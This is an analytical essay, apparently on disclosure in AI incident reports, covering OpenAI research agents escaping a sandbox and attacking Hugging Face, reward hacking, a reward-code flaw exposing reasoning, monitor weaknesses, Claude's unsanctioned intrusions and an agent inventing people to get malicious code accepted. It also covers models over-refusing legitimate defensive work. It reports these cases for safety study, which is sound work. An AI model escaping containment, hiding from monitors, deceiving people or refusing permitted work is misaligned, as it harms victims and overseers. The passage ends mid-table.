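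The lesson about the cause is weaker if the report doesn't name the reward signal. If OpenAI had written only that "an additional reward signal" had upset the balance, other developers would have known to test their changes in combination but not where to look first. Because OpenAI identified the signal as user ratings, anyone training a chatbot on such ratings had something specific to check. This revealed very little to rivals, who could see the rating buttons in ChatGPT and already knew that OpenAI collected the data.

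Publishing the weight of the signal would have helped rivals more than it helped other developers. Suppose that a developer scores each reply with a weighted average of its primary signal and users' ratings, and gives the ratings a weight of w. These scores are invented:

| | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Users' ratings | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Combined score | 0.8 − 0.3w | 0.6 + 0.3w |

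The honest reply scores higher as long as w is below one third. Suppose another developer's primary signal is a little worse at telling honest replies from flattering ones, and gives the honest reply only 0.7. The combined scores are then 0.7 − 0.2w for the honest reply and 0.6 + 0.3w for the flattering one, so the flattering reply scores higher once w passes 0.2. If the first developer reported that a weight of 0.25 had worked well and the second copied it, the second would train its model to flatter people.

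A safe weight for ratings depends on a developer's other rewards, so each laboratory has to find its own by raising the weight and measuring flattery as it goes. To do this, it has to know that ratings can favour flattery and compete with other signals. OpenAI published both facts, but it could not say how much of the problem came from the ratings and how much from the other changes. A developer that blamed only the ratings could miss a flaw in how its model uses memory, which OpenAI found made flattery worse in some cases.

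### Reward code that could read the chain of thought

Some training failures come from coding mistakes. Developers read a model's chain of thought to catch it planning something it shouldn't. If rewards depend on the chain of thought, training may teach the model to write reasoning that looks good but is a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Developers therefore try to keep the chain of thought hidden from the code that assigns rewards.

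Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that a technical error had let reward code see chains of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes during the training of Claude Mythos Preview (an episode is one attempt at one task). In some cases the code included preference models, which score answers by how much people would probably like them. The error affected only graphical interface use, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. It had also affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

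Anthropic does not know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing it. In one test, a model has to carry out a side task without a monitor noticing. When the chains of thought were long, earlier models almost never managed this, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. Anthropic does not claim that the error caused the increase, and a more capable model might have improved anyway.

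The safety lesson is that developers should check exactly what their reward code receives. Another laboratory can do this by reading its own code and logs, without knowing anything about Anthropic's tasks. Anthropic could omit the 8% figure and the three areas without weakening the lesson.

Rivals gain little from these details. Every affected episode was in one of the three areas, so those areas must make up at least 8% of Anthropic's reinforcement learning, but a rival cannot tell how much more. But customers, regulators and outside researchers who rely on these three models' chains of thought need to know how much of the training was affected before they decide how far to trust them. The deletion test covers only other developers, so a company that relied on it alone might remove a figure the public has good reason to want.

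### How specific the lesson has to be

One view is that developers need only a general statement, such as "rewarding models on tasks that cannot be solved teaches them to cheat". On this view, the mechanism is the same everywhere, but each laboratory has different tasks, graders and models, so it has to examine its own training whatever OpenAI publishes.

A laboratory does not need to know what proportion of OpenAI's tasks were broken to conclude that it should look for broken tasks of its own. Suppose it trains on 1,000 tasks, of which 20 are broken. An agent that probes its surroundings whenever it gets stuck finds a rewarded way around 5 of the 20, while an agent that never probes earns nothing on any of them. The two agents do equally well on the other 980 tasks, so probing earns more reward overall. This would still be true with only a few broken tasks, as long as probing sometimes succeeded.

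The proportion of broken tasks would matter if probing also made the agent worse at ordinary tasks. If the agent failed 1% of the solvable tasks because it wasted time probing, it would lose about 10 rewards to gain 5, and probing would increase its total reward only if at least 39 of the 1,000 tasks were broken. However, OpenAI found that probing was particularly common when the expected tools or internet access were missing, which is closer to the behavior of an agent that probes only when it is stuck. The calculation does not show how quickly an agent would learn to probe, and other training might outweigh the effect of a handful of bad tasks.

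Laboratories can act on the general statement. Before training, Anthropic examines its environments for possible reward hacks and places where the instructions and the reward do not match. It found and fixed numerous problems, but says it missed some. Any laboratory training on a similar scale can expect to find such problems too. OpenAI says that unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

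The field already knew the general statement, which limits its use. OpenAI had published work on reward hacking a decade earlier and had patched the vast majority of the hacks it found, but it took a break-in at another company to make it search its training records for these particular behaviours. A laboratory that read only the general statement would probably feel that it had the problem under control.

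A laboratory might also take the statement as advice to remove every task that no model has solved, which would miss both of OpenAI's examples. The social site task would have counted as solved because the agent got its reward. The library task had a real programming goal, and its weakness was in the testing tool. To find problems like these, a laboratory has to review the attempts that earned a reward, and the two examples make this much clearer than the general statement does.

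The opposite view is that a developer cannot act without knowing which data, reward and proportion produced the effect. This is most convincing when the cause is an imbalance. Anthropic once found that its model was refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. It traced the problem to an imbalance between datasets meant to teach agents to behave safely, which made the model refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. It corrected the balance only after showing that those features affected how often the model refused. A warning that safety data can be unbalanced would have given its engineers very little help.

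Anthropic's datasets would not help another laboratory much, because that laboratory's datasets are different. The other laboratory could use Anthropic's method, which is to change the style of a request while keeping its content the same, and see whether the model refuses more often. Anthropic described the method without publishing the data or listing the features of style.

According to The Next Web, Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, also wants the law to require companies to publish agents' traces, which show what the engineers asked for and what the agents did. Traces from July would help defenders and anyone studying the agents' decisions, but they would not show which rewards in May and June had shaped those decisions. If the traces included long stretches of reasoning, rivals could use them for distillation.

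The developers are themselves unsure what caused these failures, so even complete disclosure would not settle the question. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o failure was an early assessment. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview's tendency to work around obstacles came mainly from the model generalising wrongly from its training, though rewarded misbehaviour might have played some part. With the full training recipe, other laboratories would still have to repeat the training with parts removed to find out which parts mattered, or try to reproduce the failure on a public model.

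A concrete description of the flaw in the task and what the model did about it helps most in practice. Anthropic tested a key part of its training monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks, and the monitor component detected about 90% of them often enough to rate them as a severe issue. Anthropic described the hacks it missed, which included doing only the part of a task that would be graded and stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it. Other laboratories can add these hacks to their own tests straight away, and the descriptions contain no dataset, reward or proportion that a rival could copy.

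Companies can describe remedies in the same way. OpenAI is making more use of graders that reward a model for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. When Anthropic found Mythos Preview taking more access than it should, the company added environments that reward the model for avoiding this but not for finishing the task, so that the model would have no reason to do the same thing less visibly. Another developer can copy the idea without seeing the environments, and companies that publish such ideas lose little if others train safer models as a result.

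Persistence is the exception. Checking for broken tasks takes fairly little effort, so a plausible warning is enough reason for a laboratory to do it. Training agents to be less persistent would make them worse at complex tasks, for which, as OpenAI itself says, persistence is crucial. A laboratory would first want to know how much of the July behaviour came from persistence, and whether somewhat less of it would have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI has not said how much each cause contributed, and it redacted a passage in the report by Wijk and colleagues about how it trained the research model. The training-data experiments that METR has proposed could answer the question. Their most useful result would be how the risk changes as an agent becomes more persistent, which a rival could use to decide how persistent to make its own agents.

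## Safeguards, monitoring and infrastructure

OpenAI's training helps explain why its agents looked for a way out, but gaps in its safeguards let them get out. A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harmful behaviour by a model, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous requests, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, or an isolated test environment. Developers have reason to keep the details of a safeguard private, because a rival might copy it and an attacker might use the details to get past it.

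### Rivals and attackers

An attacker wants to know where a particular system is weak, so useful details include passwords, internal machine names, behaviour a monitor overlooks, and unrepaired flaws. A law-abiding rival has little use for these and wants to know what makes the safeguard work well, such as the examples used to train a classifier, the instructions a monitor follows, and how the developer keeps false alarms rare. A reviewer who looks only for passwords and machine names will leave the commercially valuable details in the report.

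Security details also stop being sensitive sooner than commercial secrets do. A password is harmless once the company has changed it, and a flaw is much less dangerous once everyone has repaired it, so a developer can publish these details later. But a good set of training examples is just as valuable to a rival after the flaw is repaired.

Security redactions are meant to keep information from attackers, while commercial redactions are meant to keep it from competitors. Other developers should hear early about a weakness that an attacker could use, because they may have it too, but they are the people a company would least want to give its training examples to. A developer that cuts a passage "for security reasons" should therefore be willing to show it to other developers in confidence, perhaps under the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement. If it refuses, its reason is probably commercial,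 although it may doubt that the others can keep a secret.

Some details, such as a monitor's full instructions, are useful both to rivals, who can copy them, and to attackers, who can plan around them. The attacker may be one of the developer's own agents. According to OpenAI, on 19 July its agents read 956 secrets stored in the company's cloud systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A future model could also learn about a monitor if a published description of it ends up in the model's training text.

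### Monitoring and the 30-minute target

Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring focused more on its staff's use of coding agents than on research. The company has since extended it to reinforcement learning and to tests of its most advanced models, and wants it to cover every run in which a model can use tools. The monitors check for signs of deception, reward hacking, data theft, sabotage and attempts to bypass security.

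When a monitor detects something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the run. It is also building a way to stop tests when nobody answers the page.

The pausing rule is probably more useful to other developers than the monitor. Under that rule, the staff who let the test continue after the 27 June alert would have had to prove that nothing was wrong. The same mistake is still possible, because OpenAI does not define a false alarm, and someone in a hurry could call an alert false because "it's only a test".

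The 30-minute target would not have been enough by itself. On 11 July, live credentials appeared on the agents' message board 26 minutes after the agents first managed to read Hugging Face's internal data. OpenAI counts the 30 minutes from when a monitor surfaces the activity, and it has not said how long that usually takes. The target can prevent harm only if the monitors pick up earlier signs. OpenAI says its current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. But it improved the system after learning what the agents had done, and the outside investigators did not examine how effective the safeguards were.

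OpenAI also left out how often its monitors raise false alarms, which determines whether a laboratory has enough staff to follow the rule. If a laboratory carries out a million runs a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000, staff will receive 100 false alarms a day. At 30 minutes each, these would take 50 hours to review. At a rate of one in 100,000, they would take five. Other developers could use OpenAI's rate to plan their staffing, but they would soon learn their own by running a monitor. A rival would be more interested in how OpenAI achieved a low rate, if it did.

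### Network isolation

In July, the agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach a shared service that had one. OpenAI's new design allows connections only to a short list of approved destinations. It also bars high-risk runs from reaching the internet indirectly, except through a tightly controlled service that supplies saved web content for tasks that need it. Separate gateways and firewalls enforce these limits, and OpenAI is trying to prevent anything inside a run from changing them. High-risk code must run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates it from the real one. One layer of network controls surrounds each sandbox, and another surrounds the cluster of machines.

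Very little of this would help a rival compete, since security engineers have long recommended overlapping controls. Other developers may still have overlooked indirect routes. A laboratory that has cut its test machines off from the internet needs to list every service those machines can still reach, and what each of those services can reach in turn. It can do this without knowing how OpenAI arranges its network.

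OpenAI did not publish the list of approved destinations, which an attacker would want. It also says it is adding deception-based tripwires, presumably decoys that set off an alarm when an intruder touches them, but does not describe them or say where they are. Both omissions protect OpenAI from attackers, and other developers lose nothing by them.

### The figures for two production set-ups

OpenAI published numbers on how its models behave in the form customers use. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym tries to compromise infrastructure outside its task. In OpenAI's research tests, models usually receive a short, generic system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before it starts work. Customers' versions have longer prompts and a different harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools.

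OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt. It also reports a preliminary result that the tendency could fall to less than 1% of the baseline with the harness and system prompt of Codex, its coding product. The two figures are nearly the same, since a 100-fold fall leaves 1%, and OpenAI does not say whether they come from separate experiments.

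It does not give the baseline either, so readers cannot tell how many attempts would remain. About 700 agents joined the attack in July, and 1% of that is seven, which might still be too many. Forlini reports that, according to METR, one agent designed a way to get data out of Hugging Face and hundreds of others were using it within hours. But if most agents had stayed within bounds, the few that did not would have had much less help.

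Other developers can learn that a model may behave far worse in research tests than it does as a product, and that better instructions may be an easy precaution. OpenAI says the Codex prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, which is enough for another laboratory to write its own prompt. OpenAI did not separate the effect of the prompt from that of the harness. Knowing which mattered more would help, since changing a prompt takes an afternoon and rebuilding a harness can take months. A rival would want the full text of the prompt and the design of the harness, because they are part of what makes Codex worth buying.

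The same part of OpenAI's report also recommends the company's products. Codex has an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks risky actions before the first carries them out. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs that OpenAI tested. OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers would also have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. This reassures customers but is less helpful to a laboratory running the same kind of test, which has to leave such classifiers off.

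| What OpenAI disclosed | What another developer needs | What a rival could sell | What an attacker could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of reasoning in training and tests | To cover research as well as products | An accurate monitor | The behaviour it misses |
| 30 minutes to notify staff, and 30 more to rule out a false alarm | The rule that a run stops unless staff can clear it | Nothing | A rough idea of how long it has |
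| Layers of network isolation | To trace indirect routes to the internet | Very little | The approved destinations |
| Far fewer attempts under production set-ups | To give models in tests clear limits | The prompt and the harness | The exact wording of the prompt |

OpenAI published nearly everything in the second column. It revealed only the response times from the last two, and these were probably worth disclosing because a developer that adopts the rule has to choose some deadline, and an attacker could guess that a large company responds within an hour or so.

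### Flaws in other companies' software

A vague lesson is usually good enough for monitoring and isolation, but it is almost useless when the flaw is in software that many companies use. The agents exploited a shared service called Artifactory, which is made by the software company JFrog and which OpenAI ran on its own machines. A warning that "a package service had a flaw" would leave thousands of companies searching through different products. Artifactory's users needed the product name and the fixed version number.

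The details of the Artifactory flaw are not proprietary to any AI developer. OpenAI's rivals can use them to protect themselves, but not to build better models or win its customers. Rivals do learn that OpenAI used Artifactory, but that fact has little competitive value. The only good reason to withhold the details is that attackers could use them before other Artifactory customers have installed the fix.

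Under the security industry's standard procedure, whoever discovers a flaw tells the vendor privately, the vendor repairs it, and the public hears about it afterwards. OpenAI already had a similar policy for flaws it discovers through its own use of other companies' software. It reported the first flaw to JFrog on 6 July.

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), published on 27 July, told customers that a fix was available. JFrog's cloud customers already had it, while those who ran the software themselves had to upgrade to a specified version. Willison noted that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI staff with finding eight separate flaws. OpenAI named Artifactory on 28 July. Hugging Face's timeline had mentioned only an unspecified package service, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI did not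 describe how the flaws worked until its report of 26 August, so customers had about a month to upgrade first.

The order of events was sensible, but repairing flaws quickly would not have been enough while agents could keep finding new ones. JFrog offers its speed as a reason to trust it. It says that OpenAI was running fully patched software less than two days after "the first security event", but not which event it means. Agents had been misusing Artifactory since May, and on 8 July, two days after OpenAI's first report to JFrog, they reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw.

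A vendor may also publish details that the AI developer would rather keep private. In an update on 5 August, JFrog added that the chain of events had taken three million GPU hours (hours of work by the specialized chips that run AI models). JFrog's customers did not need this figure to upgrade their software. It may have come from OpenAI's presentation of its reconstruction at the Black Hat security conference that week, but the example shows why a developer and a vendor should compare drafts before either one publishes.

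Naming companies can be unfair to them. OpenAI's report refers to one affected service only as "Organization 1", and OpenAI found no sign that the agents had harmed that service's systems beyond misusing one customer's account. Modal, a cloud computing company, was named, and early reports suggested that the agents had broken into its systems. Hugging Face later had to clarify that they had entered a Modal customer's unprotected application, not the platform itself. Leaving out a company's name protects it from this kind of confusion, which is a separate reason for secrecy from worries about rivals or attackers. The lesson for Modal's customers is that they should not leave such applications open to anyone, and it does not depend on whose application it was.

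### The victim's report and OpenAI's

Hugging Face gave more technical detail than OpenAI. At the end of July, Forlini compared the 23 pages she had printed out from Hugging Face with the seven bullet points OpenAI had added to its notice. When OpenAI's full report came out in August, Forlini still judged it "notably less technical". It was almost all text with a timeline at the end, while Hugging Face had included lines of code and evidence from its own systems.

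Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) includes representative examples of the commands the agents ran. According to a note under Hugging Face's animated replay of the attack, the company removed or generalized live credentials, machine names and indicators (traces that identify a particular attack), but showed the agents' techniques as it had observed them. These redactions guard against attackers. The company had already repaired the underlying weaknesses, and it said it was publishing the details "because the technique matters more than the incident", according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*.

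Hugging Face could be open because it had not trained the model. Its engineers could not see the agents' reasoning, so they did not have to decide whether publishing an extract would help another laboratory. Its readers were mostly people who defend computer systems, and for them the lesson was in the commands. OpenAI's most important readers were other developers, who could learn more from its charts of misbehaviour in training than from any code. The lack of code in OpenAI's report is therefore weak evidence that it was hiding something.

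The missing prompt is harder to excuse. Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report leaves out the instructions its researchers gave the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard templates that a company can use as they are or adapt, and OpenAI did not respond when Forlini asked about this. An attacker could do little with the prompt for a test that OpenAI has since switched off. A rival might learn something about how OpenAI gets the best performance from its models, but OpenAI could have avoided that by saying in general terms whether the prompt told agents which systems were off limits. Anthropic disclosed this about its own tests.

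### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's July notice led Anthropic to search its own records for similar behaviour. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the search and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) a week later, on 30 July. Among 141,006 test runs, it found six in which Claude had reached the internet and broken into real systems, belonging to three organizations in all. The two organizations it managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

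The models had been doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which they break into a simulated system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. The instructions also set no limits on where to look. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were part of the exercise.

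Another developer can apply the safety lesson immediately by checking every route to the internet before a test, watching the logs while it runs, and telling the model what it may access. These steps don't require Anthropic's prompt, the victims' names or the design of the test. Anthropic withheld the names to protect the victims, and for the same reason promised to release only one of the transcripts, with light redactions. Competitors learned which outside company tests Anthropic's models and roughly how many runs the search covered, but neither fact would change much of what they do.

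However, reporting quickly meant that Anthropic published a judgment it later withdrew. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the systems it was attacking were simulated. By the time of a later assessment, Anthropic had found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and it concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards treating the real internet as a simulation despite considerable evidence to the contrary. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers edited the record to make the evidence clearer, and stopped only when they made it unmistakable.

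The short July report gave the right lesson about infrastructure within a week, without needing to reveal secrets. But a laboratory that read only that report might have fixed its network settings and left its training unchanged. The lesson about the model took several more weeks and much more evidence. This time Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could examine it, even though its rivals could also read it.

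Anthropic also explained how it had widened its search. The earlier search had relied on an AI agent to look through the records, and it had missed the batch that contained the fourth incident. In the wider search, Anthropic first scanned about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then read the 9.2 million (about 2%) that matched. This identified the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Other developers can copy this method, which doesn't require a capable model to read every transcript.

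The assessment reports how Anthropic's safeguards would have performed. New monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably catch this behaviour. The cybersecurity classifiers on the Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, and the classifiers in the automatic mode of Claude Code, its coding product, would have blocked two of them. A set of monitors that read chains of thought afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, and Anthropic briefly explained why.

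Knowing why the monitor was weak could help an attacker but would give a competitor nothing to sell. Other laboratories with similar monitors need to know this to check whether theirs have the same weakness. Anthropic had a strong case for publishing because its other safeguards would have stopped the incident and it was already working on a fix. If the monitor had been its only protection, Anthropic would have done better to tell other developers privately first.

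### Anthropic's quality faults of 2025

Developers say even less about the infrastructure that delivers finished models to customers. Anthropic described part of its own in September 2025, in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, after faults made some of Claude's answers worse during August and early September. The faults were not an AI incident, because no AI system had exceeded its limits, but the postmortem is a good example of a company giving up some secrecy to explain what went wrong.

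Anthropic said it runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. A wrong setting on servers with Google's chips occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A third fault exposed an error in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for Google's chips.

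Rivals learned something about how Anthropic spreads its work across suppliers and directs requests between servers. But a single sentence would have been enough to teach other developers the main precaution, which is to keep testing the quality of answers on each kind of chip after launch. The compiler error is more like the flaws in Artifactory, because it was in Google's software and other companies using the same compiler had to know which operation was faulty.

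Anthropic acknowledged that it did not usually publish this much about its infrastructure. Some users had suspected the company of secretly weakening its models to save money, and it denied ever reducing quality because of demand. A general apology would have taught other engineers nearly as much but would not have convinced those users. The deletion test would have removed the description of the servers, which was the most persuasive part of the explanation.

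### Safeguards as a product

Developers often write about safeguards as a shared concern. OpenAI said the lessons of July apply to the whole industry, and Anthropic urged other laboratories to search their records as it had. They have good reason to mean it, because a serious accident at any laboratory could bring restrictions on all of them, and no company wants its systems attacked by a competitor's runaway agents.

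AI companies also sell safeguards. In *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, Kovacs (2026) reported on 2 September that Anthropic had introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combine automated monitoring for misuse with a promise not to retain customers' data. This combination is difficult because spotting misuse usually requires keeping some record of what customers do. A rival that learned how Anthropic had done it could offer the same product to banks and hospitals.

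Safeguards that block legitimate work can lose a company customers. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the July attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but they refused much of the work because it resembled an attack, so Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Hugging Face now advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident. A classifier that could reliably tell defenders from attackers would have kept that work with Anthropic.

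Better safeguards can also let a company release a stronger model sooner. A developer might release a model only if attackers succeed with no more than one in a million requests. If they would succeed 100 times in a million against its current model without safeguards, the safeguards must stop 99% of those successes. If they would succeed 400 times against a stronger model, the safeguards must stop 99.75%. A company that can already do this can release the stronger model while its rivals keep working on their safeguards or offer their models only to approved customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both limit their most capable cybersecurity models to approved customers, through Trusted Access for Cyber and Project Glasswing.

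The gain in this example comes entirely from moving from 99% to 99.75%, preferably without refusing more legitimate requests. The training examples and techniques that achieve this would be valuable to a rival, unlike the advice that monitors should cover training runs or that staff should pause a run they cannot explain. The failures behind the July intrusion, as OpenAI described them in its August report, mostly involved basic practices like these. Monitoring did not cover the tests, staff did not act on an alert, and a shared service gave the agents a way out. OpenAI could explain all of these failures without revealing how its best classifiers work.

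Internal safeguards have some competitive value even though nobody buys them. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model involved and of models derived from it, and it restarts work only case by case under new restrictions. A rival that copied OpenAI's isolation design might avoid a similar halt. To deny rivals this small advantage, OpenAI would have had to keep quiet about the precaution most likely to prevent another intrusion. A developer that does this accepts a higher chance of becoming the next victim.

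## Capability levels and computing budgets

An AI incident report also shows what the model can do, because it usually gives the task, the result, the time taken and the number of agents, much as a developer does when publishing a benchmark score. In OpenAI's report on the July intrusion, one of the main safety findings depends on figures about what its models can and cannot solve.

A rival cannot tell from the intrusion what one agent would have managed alone, because hundreds of agents were sharing credentials and working attacks. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the attackers were instances of the research model and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, but they do not say how many agents of each kind OpenAI had launched. If OpenAI launched 19 research-model agents for every Sol agent, the two models were equally likely to join the attack.

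### What 198 unsolved tasks reveal

OpenAI reported that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, which implies that each of the other 700, or 78%, had been solved by at least one model. No single model can have solved more than 700, but the best one may have solved far fewer. For example, two models that each solved 400 tasks, with 100 in common, would together have solved all 700, but each would have scored only 45%.

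Repeated attempts raise the total further. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 tries, and a task solved once counts the same as one solved every time. A rival would learn much more from one model's success rate on a single attempt with a stated budget, but OpenAI did not give that rate.

Some of the 700 solutions may not be real. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken through the weakness the task specifies. If that share applies to the tasks, only about 540 to 630 of them are solvable as intended, yet OpenAI's models solved 700. Either the estimate is too high, or the models obtained between 70 and 160 answers in some other way. OpenAI's scorer would not have detected this, because it checked only whether the answer was right. Agents on the message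 board worked out within hours how the test generated its answers. But if many had submitted answers calculated this way, fewer than 198 tasks would have remained unsolved, unless OpenAI left those attempts out of its count.

OpenAI's report counts the 198 tasks but does not list them. A list would be more useful to other developers, because anyone running ExploitGym could remove those tasks or watch them closely. It would also be more useful to rivals, who could see which tasks OpenAI's models had solved and their own had not. A laboratory can make its own list by noting which tasks its models never solve, but that list will include some that are merely too hard for them.

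### What the agents discussed

The safety finding that rests on this count is the 93% share of unsolved tasks among those the agents discussed. It makes each unsolved task about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI could have published this ratio without saying how many tasks its models had solved, but then it would have had to leave out the 93% as well. With both figures, a rival can calculate that 22% of the tasks were unsolved.

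The ratio probably overstates how strongly a hopeless task pushes an agent towards the message board. An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, while an agent that can't solve it keeps working and has more time to find the board and write on it. Some of the difference would therefore appear even if both kinds of agent were equally inclined to look for a way out. Whatever the cause, agents stuck on impossible tasks still warrant the closest monitoring.

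Harder tasks and larger token budgets could make an agent more likely to join the message board and the attack. OpenAI published a chart of participation by reasoning effort. Other developers can act on the direction of these relationships without knowing any absolute budget. They can monitor long runs more closely, stop a run once the agent has concluded that its task is impossible, and repeat their safety tests before giving agents more tokens.

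### Budgets "far beyond" those of products

OpenAI described its larger test budgets as "far beyond" those in its products. A rival can buy the products and estimate their budgets, which gives it a starting point, but it still cannot tell whether the largest test budget was three times as big or a hundred times.

The phrase also suggests that OpenAI's models were still getting better results with more tokens, since OpenAI would otherwise have had little reason to pay for them. But OpenAI wanted to find the most its models could do, whatever the cost, so it might have paid for a very small improvement.

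Other published details narrow the range. The outside investigators left out exact budgets at OpenAI's request, but wrote that some agents had enough to run for many days and that transcripts often came to many millions of tokens. A transcript's length is not the same as the budget, because it also includes what the agent read, but a rival can still compare it with a public figure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, limited its cybersecurity tests in May 2026 to 2.5 million tokens per task, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. AISI said this limit made its results easier to compare but caused them to understate what the models could do.

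A rival could also estimate how much computing each agent used from JFrog's published figure of three million GPU hours. The investigators say that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were between 20,000 and 90,000, and the figure covered only those agents, each used between 33 and 150 GPU hours on average. This is a guess, because JFrog did not say what its figure covered, but removing the budgets was meant to prevent such guesses.

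### When the number is the lesson

A developer deciding how long to let its agents work needs to know whether the behaviour begins only above a certain budget, and what that budget is, as well as the direction of the relation. The table shows two invented patterns. In the first, an agent stuck on an impossible task has a 2% chance of going out of bounds with each unit of budget it spends. In the second, no agent goes out of bounds until it has spent more than five units.

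| Budget | Share out of bounds, steady risk | Share out of bounds, threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 2% | 0% |
| 5 units | 10% | 0% |
| 10 units | 18% | 18% |
| 50 units | 64% | 64% |

Both patterns fit the statement that the behaviour rises with the budget, but they call for different precautions. If there is a threshold, limiting every agent to five units solves the problem. If the risk is steady, the limit only makes each agent less likely to go out of bounds, and the developer may lose even that benefit by launching more agents to get the same amount of work done. A thousand agents with ten units each would produce about 183 that go out of bounds, while two thousand with five units each would produce about 192. If the risk is steady, the developer should therefore spend its money on monitoring.

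The table uses relative units, and a developer could publish the shape of its own curve in the same way. To set a limit, however, other laboratories would need to know the size of one unit. The developer could express it as a multiple of the budget in a public product, for example by saying that the behaviour begins at ten times the highest setting in ChatGPT. A rival could work out the absolute number from the product, but that number is not the most valuable secret here. Rivals would learn that OpenAI had tested at ten times the product's budget, which "far beyond" already suggests, but not how much further it went or how much better its models did with the extra tokens.

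The multiple would be less useful to other laboratories than it looks. It would need a date because products change. More importantly, another laboratory's model may need more tokens to do the same work, so a limit copied from OpenAI could cut off its agents too early.

A better unit would be the number of tokens a model typically uses on the tasks it solves. If successful attempts take about 2 million tokens and the trouble begins at 12 million, the developer could report that it begins at six times the usual length of a successful attempt. A rival would learn the factor of six but neither of the numbers behind it. A laboratory whose model usually needs 5 million tokens would start watching at 30 million, whereas a copied limit of 12 million would stop many runs that were going well. It is unknown whether the same factor holds for different models, and several developers would have to publish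 theirs to find out.

Elapsed time is a cruder measure, but it is already public. The earliest agents that Wijk and colleagues studied started at about 21:00 on 7 July, and the first message on a new board appeared about 19 hours later, so a 24-hour limit on each run would not have prevented the board from forming. A time measured at one laboratory is also hard to apply at another, because it depends on how fast the model runs.

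The average agent is also a poor guide for setting a limit. One agent with an unusually large budget took over another agent's notes and became a coordinator. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. A few very long runs may matter more than the rate of misbehaviour across all runs, so a developer needs to know the largest budgets as well as the typical ones.

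Budget limits can also cause problems. Some agents on the board looked for others that had little budget left, and so had less to lose, and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. With shorter budgets, more agents would be near their limits at any given moment, but there would also be less time to recruit them.

OpenAI has promised to set another kind of threshold, based on how severely a model misbehaves during training. The severity will determine whether OpenAI contains the model immediately, corrects it while training continues, or corrects it before the next run. It has not published the levels. They would provide most of what a laboratory writing its own rules could learn from this approach, and would help a rival build a better model only slightly. A company might still be reluctant to publish them because outsiders could then check whether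 it had kept to them.

### The UK institute's report

AISI has no model to sell, so its incident is a useful comparison. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks that it was comparing. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and AISI stopped the tests within about an hour.

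In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Willison reproduces a description of the episode from AISI's technical report, with a timeline that runs to 34.5 hours. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

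AISI reported how many times it had run the two models involved, which makes it possible to work out a rate for each.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
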